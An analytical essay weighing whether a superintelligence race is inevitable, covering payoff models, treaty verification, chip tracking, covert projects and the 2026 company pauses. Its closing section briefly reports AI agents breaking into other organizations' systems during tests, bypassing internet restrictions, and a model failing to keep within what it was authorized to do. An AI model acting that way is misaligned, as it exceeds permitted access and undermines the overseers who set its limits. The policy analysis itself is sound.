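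He considers an international safety treaty "fanciful" because governments that understood superintelligence well enough to fear it would also understand that falling a few months behind might leave them behind permanently. Each would be tempted to break the treaty and would know that the others were too.

Aschenbrenner thinks a halt on superintelligence would be less stable than the nuclear arms control of the 1980s. The superpowers cut their arsenals substantially but kept thousands of warheads, so a country that secretly built more could not have overwhelmed the other side. He thinks a halt would be more like an agreement to have no nuclear weapons at all, under which the first country to cheat would gain an enormous advantage. His claim about inevitability thus rests on how much a country could gain by cheating.

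He does take the danger into account, however. He expects that a developer may have to stop for six months at a critical moment, or spend much of its computing power on alignment. He argues that an alliance of democracies could do this and stay ahead if its lead were two years, but not if it were two months. Once the United States was clearly winning, it could offer China and others a share of the benefits if they accepted safety rules and nonproliferation.

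In the game above, the chance of catastrophe is the same however many states race. Aschenbrenner's argument implies that a state with a comfortable lead faces less danger than two states racing when neither is far ahead. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 0.4 if both race, but only 0.1 if one races alone. Racing alone then gives a payoff of 5 × 0.9 = 4.5, which is better than the 4 from mutual restraint, and racing against a rival still gives 1.2, which is better than 0, so the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether a lead would make the leader safe.

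Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that it would not. They accept two assumptions behind the case for racing: that the winner gains a decisive military advantage, and that states are well-informed and rational. They then try to show that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous. They do not estimate how likely people are to lose control of superintelligence.

They argue that a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden jump in capability, because if AI improved gradually, other states could catch up or intervene before the leader had won. But a sudden jump would leave little time to develop new ways of controlling the system, and methods that worked on earlier systems might fail on one that was far more capable. Aschenbrenner's leader might have two years before its rival caught up but only weeks to understand the system it had built.

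The prospect of a decisive advantage would also give the losing state a reason to attack first. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid such an attack. Its nuclear-armed rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then they would not be racing and the United States would not need to race either. It might hide its progress, but data centers, power use and the movements of researchers would be hard to conceal. Or China might think it had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be so close that the American lead would offer no margin for safety. Espionage makes the problem worse, because China would either steal the research and keep up or be unable to steal it and have more reason to attack. Aschenbrenner partly agrees, since he expects strong incentives to disable a rival's computing clusters before the rival gains an irreversible lead.

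Even a state that avoided war and kept control of its AI system might lose its form of government. A company, project leader or security agency with power over every foreign army would also have power over its own country's courts and voters. Katzke and Futerman think a secret, hurried project would be especially likely to end this way. If they are right, the case for racing to protect democracy is weaker.

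Their illustrative payoffs favor restraint much more than the ones above. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, and a state that races alone gets 2 while the other gets 0. (Their table matches their text only if the first number in each cell belongs to the player choosing the column.) With these payoffs, holding back has the higher expected payoff if the rival's restraint is more than about 11 percent likely, which is why they can say that inspectors need not be perfect. In the earlier game, with r = 0.4, the threshold was 55 percent. Imperfect verification can support an agreement in both cases, but how much imperfection the agreement can tolerate could differ greatly.

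Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a rational state races. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that China has a 20 percent chance of building it if the United States does not. If American leaders consider Chinese superintelligence as bad as human extinction, they will accept the 10 percent risk. An agreement that reduced China's chance of building it to 5 percent would reverse the decision, even though it would not make American superintelligence any safer.

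Unlike Katzke and Futerman, Tegmark estimates the danger in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), and he considers it very high. He thinks developers will probably build AGI before anyone knows how to align or control it. He calls the competition a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either finishes, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race is better off than the loser. In the game above, this puts r close to 1, so racing alone yields almost nothing, while holding back yields 4 if the rival does the same.

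Tegmark also thinks restraint would be more rewarding than people suppose. He wants countries to develop "tool AI", which people can control and use for specific purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars, under national safety standards like those for drugs and aircraft. AGI would have to wait until somebody could show it was safe. The United States and China would adopt these standards for their own benefit and could later cooperate in pressing them on other countries. If he is right, states do not have to begin with a treaty. One commenter on his post objected that the winning move is agreement, which is different from refusing to play. The objection is fair if r is 0.6 or even 0.8, because a state that stops alone still loses to a rival that races successfully. It matters less as r approaches 1, because the rival becomes unlikely to win too.

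Another commenter suggested that the real disagreement is about whether to fear loss of control or permanent authoritarian rule more. Someone who thinks China would use superintelligence to rule the world forever may accept a substantial risk of extinction to prevent it. Katzke and Futerman treat the two outcomes as equally bad for a state that cares only about its survival, and the game likewise assigns 0 to both. But citizens and some of their leaders might reasonably prefer living under a foreign power to being dead.

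Losing the race might also be less disastrous than either side assumes. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not make possible either a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power or a perfect defense against one. Nobody could properly test such a strike in advance, and the defender could use decoys, disconnect its systems or find other ways to deliver its weapons. If he is right, even a much richer and better-armed winner could not safely invade the loser. Suppose, then, that a state that holds back gets 3(1 − r) instead of 0 when its rival races. With r = 0.4, that is 1.8, compared with 1.2 from racing. Holding back would be the better choice whatever the rival did, so a state would not need to trust its rival.

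Fearon's argument is about AGI and today's kinds of deterrent. Aschenbrenner imagines superintelligence that finds submarines, sends millions of tiny drones to sabotage missiles and builds thousands of interceptors for every incoming warhead. It is hard to say which of them is right, because the weapons Aschenbrenner describes do not exist. Fearon's argument would make racing less attractive, but only if leaders believed it.

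States also need a way to see whether their rivals are holding back. In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because civilian and military AI are often identical and inspectors would have to look into military and economic secrets to tell them apart. Katzke and Futerman draw on Vaynman and Volpe's earlier work but are more hopeful about controlling superintelligence. They agree that controlling AI in general would probably fail, but argue that a superintelligence project would need unusually large data centers, and that inspecting it would reveal fewer secrets because the economy would not yet depend on superintelligence. They concede that this could change if developers learned to train such systems with much less computing power or across scattered sites.

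### More than two players

Premise 1 requires only that somebody continues, so the number of states or companies able to build superintelligence matters as well as their incentives. If each of n capable actors independently abstains with probability 0.9, the chance that at least one proceeds is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 19 percent for two actors and 65 percent for ten. To keep the risk at 19 percent with ten actors, each would have to abstain with a probability of about 98 percent.

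As with the five projects in the earlier example, the parties probably don't act independently, because a treaty ties each party's restraint to that of the others. Governments also watch the same AI systems and would learn of the same accidents, so a frightening event could make all of them more cautious at once. But if one party breaks the agreement, the others may conclude that restraint is pointless and start racing too.

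Since a government can order all of its companies to stop, the actors that matter are mainly governments. *On Inevitability*, an essay on the idea that AI's arrival is certain, says that only the United States and China are serious contestants and that even Europe is irrelevant. If this is right, the outcome would depend mostly on those two governments. An agreement between two governments is hard to reach, but much easier than one among ten.

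The number of capable actors could grow if nobody prevents it. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the computation needed for a given capability. If that continues, an actor with one-hundredth of the computing power needed today would have enough in a little over four years. Better chips would shorten that time. An agreement that worked well with two capable actors might therefore become unreliable later, even if neither had changed its mind.

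The draft treaty's export controls and research limits would slow this growth. A small state that is willing to cheat and has a secret cluster is a capable actor only if it could finish before the great powers stopped it. If it would need 15 years and they would notice within two, its willingness to cheat adds very little to the risk.

### When people have left technologies alone

Incentives that look overwhelming in a game-theoretic model sometimes have little effect in practice. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which somebody could have gained substantially from a technology but did not pursue it because it would have harmed others.

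A huge potential gain does not guarantee that somebody will pursue it. For example, large countries and global organizations have so far passed up geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to reduce global warming. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, by AI Impacts, values the forgone benefits at between $1 trillion and $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century.

A country that cooled the planet would share the benefits with everyone else, though, and could not use them to conquer its neighbors. It could also wait ten years without losing its chance to act. A country that believed Aschenbrenner would think it had much more to gain by moving first in AI.

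Valuable technologies sometimes go undeveloped even when nobody objects to them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, while infections killed hundreds of thousands of Americans a year. That decade of delay came from neglect alone, which is good evidence against Mechanize's strong claim. The example is less relevant to AI now, because companies and governments are already spending enormous sums to build it.

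Biologists voluntarily paused some experiments with recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genetic material from different organisms. In 1975, at a conference at Asilomar in California, they agreed on safety guidelines, and the work continued under them. Scientists can evidently slow their own field without a treaty. But these scientists expected to resume soon, and no government thought it would lose a war because of a few months' delay, so Asilomar is better evidence that a pacing agreement could work than that a long halt could.

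Human cloning is closer to a long halt. Many countries banned it after the birth of Dolly the sheep, and the bans have largely held without a universal treaty. But few people had much to gain from cloning humans, and most found the idea repellent. Human gene editing, a related field, shows how little it takes for somebody to proceed. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, in defiance of most of his colleagues. A Chinese court sent him to prison. Other scientists could still hold back after his experiment, whereas a single successful violation of a superintelligence ban might defeat the ban's purpose.

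The most worrying precedent is biological weapons. The United States ended its offensive program in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, banned developing and stockpiling these weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its own program, partly through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government admitted to the program only in 1992.

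This supports premise 1. Most countries complied, but one of the two most powerful secretly ran a very large program for nearly two decades. It did this even though it already had thousands of nuclear warheads, which should disturb anyone who expects states to honor a treaty when they would gain little by cheating.

Mistrust also played a part. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, believed that the Americans had a secret program until he toured their former sites in 1991. The convention provided no inspectors who could have corrected him. This looks more like a trust dilemma than a prisoner's dilemma, although Alibek may not have been typical of the officials who ran the program. The Soviet case is strong evidence against relying on signatures but weak evidence about a verified halt, because a treaty on AI would probably have inspectors and large data centers are harder to disguise than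 laboratories.

The Soviet Union also gained no decisive advantage by cheating. The United States could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons, so its restraint did it little harm. States that hold back from superintelligence might be similarly protected if Fearon is right, but not if Aschenbrenner is right, in which case discovering a violation 20 years later would be useless.

Aschenbrenner cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the battleships of the leading naval powers, as evidence that disarmament can be destabilizing when technology is changing quickly. The treaty did stop a costly race in battleships for more than a decade. But governments put more effort into cruisers, which it restricted less tightly, and Japan left the treaty at the end of 1936. An AI agreement could fail in the same way if it limited large training runs and developers turned to methods that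 needed fewer chips. Still, a delay of more than a decade would give alignment researchers more time than most of them now expect to have.

### Whether expecting a race helps to cause it

Critics say that calling the race inevitable makes it more likely, and that believing it is inevitable gives people an excuse to contribute. The Cosmos Institute has published an essay on "technocalvinism", the idea that technological development is preordained and that nobody is to blame for contributing to it. A researcher who believes this can join a project she thinks is dangerous and tell herself that somebody else would have taken the job.

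The political version of the charge follows from the trust dilemma. In the earlier game with r = 0.4, a state that thinks its rival is 60 percent likely to hold back expects 2.4 from restraint and about 2.3 from racing. If a widely read essay reduces that confidence to 50 percent, the state expects 2.0 from restraint and 2.1 from racing, so it races, although only its opinion of its rival has changed. The rival may notice and start racing too, which would seem to prove the essay right.

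Public declarations could have a similar effect. Tegmark argues that if the West adopts a strategy of scaling quickly to gain military superiority, China is virtually certain to do the same, and both will neglect safety. Katzke and Futerman point out that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote of democracies using AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which gives Chinese and Russian officials a clear reason to worry. They also note that an official American commission on China recommended in 2024 that Congress fund a program like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI.

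The beliefs would not have to be accurate, either. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whatever it can actually do. A government might attack a rival's data centers because it feared a disarming strike that was technically impossible. Sarah Kreps thinks a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives would be especially dangerous because states could easily misjudge one another. She concludes that a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed is itself dangerous because companies are already cutting corners to keep up with competitors. Transparency would help in either case, and states might achieve it without speeding up.

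People who predict a race have a good reply to part of this. Governments have spies, budgets and military planners, and would learn about AI's importance without reading essays about it. Aschenbrenner expects China to mobilize when it sees AI companies' revenue soar and trillion-dollar computing clusters go up. If he is right, keeping quiet would not prevent a race, and might leave other countries unprepared for one. Predicting a race is also different from recommending one. Herd, for example, expects a race and argues against it.

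How well the reply works depends on the kind of race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state races no matter what it expects its rival to do, so predictions make no difference. Someone who thinks incentives alone make the race inevitable can therefore consistently deny that saying so does harm. In a trust dilemma, expectations can decide the outcome, so confidently predicting a race makes one slightly more likely.

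Alignment researchers have little influence over what Beijing expects of Washington, but their belief that a race is inevitable could still make one more likely by changing what they work on. If everyone who understands the danger decides that restraint is hopeless and works only on alignment, fewer people will design treaties or explain to officials why a halt might be justified despite its drawbacks. The effect would be slight if those researchers had no talent for politics, but it could be considerable if officials relied on them to judge whether the danger was serious enough to justify a treaty.

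## Whether a hidden project could outrun a verified halt

Suppose the United States, China and nearly every other country have signed the strict halt that Scher and colleagues drafted, and inspectors have begun work. Premise 1 now holds only if somebody cheats and advances quickly while doing so. A government that hides 50 chips has a covert project, meaning one that it conceals from inspectors in breach of an agreement, but that project would not advance quickly.

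*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers three kinds of violator: a state with professional security and perhaps a secret data center, an established AI company that generally obeys the law, and academics who continue out of conviction. Scher expects academics to make slow progress, if any, unless they discover a new way of building AI. Inspectors would already know about the companies and could station people inside them. States are therefore the most likely to run a project that is both hidden and fast.

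### Finding the chips

A covert project needs chips, electricity, skilled people and methods that work. Chips are the easiest to look for. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the draft treaty, Scher (2025) noted that one Nvidia H100 uses about as much electricity as an average home. A data center with 50,000 of them uses as much as a town.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the inspectors' job into three tasks: stopping monitored chips from doing forbidden work, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding hidden chips. For each task, they ask how small a violation can be before the available methods stop catching it. They call this size the "enforcement breaking point" and measure it in computation or an equivalent, such as a number of chips.

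Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could control the chips they already monitor. Inspectors could install tamper-proof cameras, measure each facility's power use and network traffic, and rerun some of its declared work to check that the owner reported it honestly. If they still had doubts, they could cut the power to the whole building. Smaller violations would make inspections more expensive because more people could commit them, but the methods would still work.

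New chips are also fairly easy to track, because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced logic chips, only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Scher estimates that about three factories produce all the main processor components. Inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory and track it to a monitored data center. If that failed, governments could stop production.

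The hardest task is finding chips hidden before the agreement began. Epoch AI, a research organization that counts the world's AI hardware, traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten, who use these figures, think investigators could trace many of the others, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. This is a rough ceiling on the size of the largest hidden cluster, and nobody has shown that such a cluster exists.

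An inspector who knows who bought a chip may still not know where it is. Satellites can help find large sites because thousands of chips need unusual cooling equipment. A data center with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs large chillers or rows of cooling towers, which look out of place on a building of its size. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hotel or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning.

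The table shows these signs alongside the time each facility would need for a given amount of computation. The draft treaty sets its limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, and two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten examine set theirs at 10²⁷ FLOP. The times are calculated for chips running at full speed, which they do not do in practice.

| Hidden chips (H100 equivalents) | How visible the facility is | Time to perform 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to perform 10²⁷ FLOP |
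|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Difficult to conceal | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | Usually detectable unless its owner disguises it | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | Resembles an ordinary commercial building | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | Fits in a container | 4 months | 320 years |

A state that hid 10,000 chips could therefore break the draft treaty's limit on a training run in just over a day. Satellites can also miss clusters more than 600 times larger than the 16 H100s that the draft lets anyone keep unmonitored. To find clusters of that size or smaller, inspectors would have to depend on sales records, informants and spies. But breaking the limit would not necessarily produce superintelligence, because the limit includes a safety margin.

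The evidence for the 10,000-chip breaking point is thin. It comes mainly from one program for recognizing data centers in satellite images, which found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed the four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, but the owners of these sites were not trying to hide them. A government could put its data center beside a smelter or paper mill that already uses a large, steady amount of electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out a deliberately hidden facility with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

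If inspectors can track new chips, a covert project will have only the chips it hid at the start. It cannot easily replace those that break, and its hardware will become outdated. The months before an agreement takes effect are therefore especially important. The draft gives each country 120 days after that date to declare its clusters and move them into monitored facilities, but negotiations would give governments much longer to prepare. Scher worries that both Washington and Beijing might "siphon a bit off to the side", along with some of their best scientists. The Soviet biological weapons program shows that a great power may cheat on this scale.

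### Why controlling chips is not enough

Better algorithms would gradually make smaller clusters dangerous. If their efficiency kept tripling each year, a job that now requires 100,000 chips would require 10,000 in about two years and 1,000 in about four. A project that satellites could easily find today would then fit in an ordinary commercial building. Preventing this depends on the draft's ban on algorithm research.

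Much of this research needs very little hardware. Scher cites Peter Barnett's 2025 study of the algorithmic innovations behind the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers produced about half of these innovations with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Eight H100s is half of what the draft treaty would let anyone own without monitoring, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

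But developers report that many ideas that work on a small model fail on a large one. A 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues found that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the size of the training run. A covert team with eight chips might collect many promising ideas without knowing which ones would help a frontier system. To find out, it would need a much larger cluster, which inspectors would be more likely to detect.

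Inspectors at monitored clusters would check training code for unfamiliar methods, so a team that had made a secret breakthrough would have trouble using it on most of the world's chips. These checks would not stop a state with a large secret data center, but they would prevent a small hidden laboratory from using the legal AI industry to test and apply its discoveries.

Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with research restrictions. Eight are for uncovering secret projects, and he expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective. A government could offer informants money, anonymity and asylum for their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays financial whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. An engineer who could expose a secret AI program might deserve much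 more.

Inspectors could also interview researchers, since few people have the skills to advance the frontier of AI. If several of a country's best AI scientists stopped publishing and could not explain what they were doing, inspectors would have a reason to look further. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff and lets member states demand a short-notice inspection of any site. No state has ever demanded one, which suggests governments may hesitate to accuse one another even when a treaty allows it.

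Known AI companies would be easier to watch. Scher suggests that software could scan their code and experiment logs and report only possible violations, so inspectors would not have to see every trade secret. Human auditors could work inside the companies, as resident inspectors have done at American nuclear power plants since 1978. Companies could also register sensitive research before starting it, which would mainly help honest companies avoid breaking the rules by accident.

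Criminal penalties would discourage many people and most investors. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to 1–10 percent of its pre-agreement level, though he calls this figure speculative. If progress were proportional to effort, a threefold improvement in algorithms would take ten years at 10 percent effort, compared with one year now. The 100,000-chip job would then take about 21 years to shrink to 10,000 chips. Progress would probably slow less than this, because the people who continued might be unusually capable and would pursue the most promising ideas first.

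AI systems that can do research would make the restrictions much harder to enforce. Today a covert project needs both experts and chips, and an expert could expose it by defecting, talking to a spouse or failing to appear at a conference. If AI could replace the experts, the project would need only chips and a copy of a capable model. Scher expects AI to be doing a substantial share of AI research by the time any agreement takes effect. Monitoring AI systems would raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, but inspectors could monitor only the systems running on chips they had found.

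### How quickly a cheat could catch up

Catching a cheat helps only if the other side still has time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates this time with a model of two countries, a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. Both move along a capability scale from 0, where AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower advances through its own research, at speed a, and through diffusion, which means learning or copying from the leader. Diffusion closes a fraction δ of the gap G each month.

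If the leader stops and a stays constant, the follower catches up after this many months:

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

If δ is 0.132 and the follower initially gains 3.9 times as much from diffusion as from its own research, T is ln(4.9)/0.132, or about 12 months. Closing a six-month gap takes that long because the follower has less to copy as it approaches the leader. Gan took the six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, not from measurements, and fitted the rest of his model to them.

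In the full model, the follower's research also speeds up as it gets more chips. Gan assumes that both countries double their compute every six months, even while they pause. Research has diminishing returns, so the amount of research they could do doubles only once a year. If both countries obey the agreement, the gap between their AI systems stays the same. But a follower that starts cheating in the second year starts with more compute than one that cheats from the first day, so it can close the same gap in less time.

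Gan then asks how much monitoring the countries would need, and whether they would pay for it. In his numerical example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race, before paying for monitoring. A country that advances secretly gets 3.2 if it isn't caught in time. If it is caught, the other country restarts its own program and both get 1.0. Cheating is no longer attractive once the chance of being caught in time reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent.

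If catching up takes T months, this requires monitoring that exposes a cheat at an average rate of at least 0.383/T per month. At the start of the pause the required rate is 0.032, so inspectors would take 31 months on average to discover a violation. Monitoring costs each country 27 times the detection rate, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. The table shows what happens as the pause continues.

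| Month in which the follower starts cheating | Catch-up time in months | Cost of the monitoring needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

After 18.9 months, the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which is when the cost passes 1.5. From then on, each country would rather race than pay for enough monitoring, even though neither has gained on the other. The five-year pause in the AI 2040 plan would need much better terms than these to last.

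A follower with more compute is dangerous from the first day. In Gan's example, a follower that is still six months behind, but has as much compute as the leader and relies entirely on its own research, catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12.0. It needs less than six months because the leader made the same progress with fewer chips. Deterring this follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring (12.0/4.4), which neither country in the example would pay for. An agreement between near equals could therefore fail at once under conditions that would support one between unequal rivals for a year and a half.

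Gan finds that halving the cost of monitoring keeps the original agreement going until month 31.8, after which a cheat could not catch up before the agreement's scheduled end. It also makes an agreement possible with the follower that has equal compute, although by Gan's formula that agreement would last only about five months. If a country needs two months to restart its own program after discovering a violation, the original agreement holds for only 10.9 months.

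The countries could also promise to do the same amount of safety research and let inspectors check it. In one example, this reduces the risk of catastrophe from 10 percent to 6.8 percent while both countries cooperate. Cooperation becomes more valuable and cheating less tempting, so the agreement lasts 25.5 months. Better security would also help, because the follower could copy less. Halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the initial catch-up time to 14.9 months.

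These figures are best treated as illustrations, because Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring without evidence about what governments value, and small changes in them move the dates considerably. At the level of monitoring that deters cheating, anyone who cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. That may be enough for a government that trusts its rival to respond to incentives, but not for someone who believes that a single success could cause human extinction. Reducing the cheat's chance of success to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring and cost more than three times what either country would accept.

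Gan also treats overtaking the paused leader as a victory in itself. In his main example, a follower that cheats throughout a 36-month pause overtakes the leader, but the leader then restarts with all the chips it has accumulated and still reaches the top of the scale first. The follower therefore wins only if it can use its temporary advantage before the leader recovers, for instance to sabotage the leader's data centers.

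### What happens when somebody gets caught

In Gan's example, the other country punishes cheating by racing again. This works only if the threat is believable. Under the much higher risks in Gan's scenario, where a race from the start of the pause has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than join the race. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research have made racing less dangerous. A government that considers the race suicidal therefore needs another way to punish a violation.

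Under the draft treaty, countries would escalate from diplomacy and sanctions to disrupting the forbidden project. Scher gave examples of each step in his talk. The 2015 nuclear deal subjected Iran to closer inspection, and the UN Security Council has imposed sanctions, visa bans and asset freezes on North Korea. As a last resort, governments could destroy the hardware. The United States and Israel used a computer worm called Stuxnet to wreck Iranian centrifuges, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025.

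*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page accompanying the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the case for force most openly. In the book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They think a leader who understood this would have no more reason to cheat on a ban than to start a nuclear war. They think people who expect cheating are imagining a leader who sees a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this estimate badly mistaken, but they accept that some government might believe it.

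Such a government would face a coalition of major powers that saw its project as a threat to their lives. Yudkowsky and Soares expect most leaders to back down. If one did not, they think limited military action would be justified, and even a war if the offending country escalated. They also want the coalition to make its intentions clear in advance, so that nobody starts a forbidden project thinking the others are bluffing.

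The obvious objection is that an attack could escalate. Iran had no nuclear weapons when the United States bombed it, but the countries best able to run a fast covert AI project include nuclear powers. An American attack on a Chinese data center could start the kind of war that arms control is supposed to prevent. A clear warning helps if both governments believe that superintelligence would kill them, but then neither has much reason to cheat. If China's leaders did not believe this, they would see the attack as an attempt to keep China weak and might retaliate even after a warning.

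Force is also useless against a data center that nobody has found. It could work better against a country that openly broke the agreement, because the draft would concentrate nearly all large clusters in buildings whose locations the other parties know. Scher and colleagues want this partly so that others can disable the chips quickly. They also mention the more drastic option of dismantling the existing chips and the factories that make them. A country that wanted to break out might then need a decade or more to rebuild, so its rivals would have much more time to respond. But people would lose the AI services that the draft is meant to preserve.

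North Korea signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Critics of arms control often cite this as a failure, but a similar 21-year delay in AI would be very valuable to alignment researchers, even if an AI treaty eventually failed.

Others object to the surveillance. Scher warns that governments could use these methods to repress opponents or suppress legitimate research, and that poorly designed rules would obstruct harmless work. Some of his methods carry little of this risk. A whistleblower channel, for example, does not require anyone to read scientists' messages. Monitoring software on researchers' computers is far more intrusive, and governments may find other uses for it once it is installed. Automated review would reduce the number of people who see private material, but citizens would still have to trust whoever decides what the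 software looks for.

Courts could also weaken a research ban. American law has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment somebody creates it, but Scher notes that courts have never clearly settled whether this is constitutional. The main case ended before it reached a higher court. If an American court struck down restrictions on AI research, China might reasonably doubt that the United States could keep its side of the agreement.

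### When a hidden project would also be fast

Gan's follower is a much stronger competitor than most covert projects would be. Its compute keeps doubling throughout the pause, so it must either be secretly using chips that inspectors are supposed to be watching or have a growing supply they don't know about. Under the controls that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, new chips would go to monitored buildings and the hidden stock would not grow.

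Gan does not calculate how quickly a project like this would advance, but his equation for the leader's progress gives a rough answer. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses every human scientist. Suppose a covert project starts from the same point with 10 percent of the leader's initial compute, gets no new chips and has nobody to copy. Because speed in the model depends on the square root of compute, the project begins at about 32 percent of the leader's speed. It falls further behind the leader's original schedule because it cannot add chips, and it needs about 8 years to finish. If it starts with 1.5 percent, it needs about 21 years.

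An 8-year project would be slow by current standards, but it could still win if everyone else had stopped. It would make a halt temporary without confirming premise 1, which requires a project that advances quickly. Other countries would have several years to find it, and each year an employee might talk or an inspector might notice something odd. Alignment researchers would also have those years to work.

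A large hidden stock could change this. Even if governments found 98.5 percent of the world's chips, the share projected in the AI 2040 plan, about 300,000 would remain hidden from a stock of today's size. At full speed, these could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in less than six weeks. But they would draw about 300 megawatts, which would be very hard to hide in one place. Spread over 30 sites, they would be harder to find but also harder to use for a single training run. That is one reason Scher and colleagues want to ban research on training across scattered sites.

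A covert project could make up for a shortage of chips more easily with better algorithms than by smuggling more chips. With 10,000 H100s, it would need about three years to perform 10²⁷ FLOP. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, it could wait two years and then reach the same capability with about four months of training. A covert project could therefore move fast with few chips if the research ban failed, especially if researchers working legally elsewhere kept publishing improvements it could use.

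The date of the agreement matters for the same reason. Scher and colleagues doubt that large secret state-run AI facilities existed in 2025, but they expect that governments may build them as they recognize what superintelligence could do for them. If a halt were signed before then, a covert project would have little hidden computing hardware and would still depend on human experts. If governments waited until AI could do the research and several of them had secret data centers, a covert project could start with a capable model, run thousands of copies of it and do without most of the people who might have reported the project.

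## Whether companies and governments would accept restraint

A halt would be easiest to enforce if governments signed an agreement before any of them had built secret data centers, but none has yet agreed to a halt. In 2026, however, AI companies paused parts of their work, some of their leaders called for a slower pace, and the United States and China began official talks about AI.

Most of this record concerns whether governments will adopt a strict agreement at all, so it does little to test premise 1, which is about whether a fast project would survive one. A company that keeps training models while its rivals train theirs has shown only how it behaves without an agreement. It may still comply with a binding one, just as a fishing crew that takes all it can from an open sea may obey a quota that binds every boat. Direct evidence on premise 1 would have to come from people who are subject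 to binding, inspected rules, or from people who are evading them.

### What companies have paused

Anthropic used to promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The policy describes the protections Anthropic intends to have in place as its models become more capable. A new version, effective from 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, the news site Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

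The new condition is hard to meet because only one company at a time can be well ahead of all the others. If every developer adopted this rule, at most one would pause at a time, and in a close race none would. The change is good evidence against relying on voluntary promises, but much weaker evidence about how Anthropic would behave under a halt that also stopped its competitors, because the company would then not risk falling behind them.

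Both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some work later in the year, after AI agents had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes OpenAI's summer pauses, and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes Anthropic's. In September OpenAI announced a broader pause, which the Press Trust of India covered in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

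| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks in summer 2026 |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Its riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks in summer 2026 |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | From late September, with no end date announced |

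The pauses known to have ended lasted only weeks. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable public model, six days later. The September pause was broader, and OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. It also shelved the planned October public release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do.

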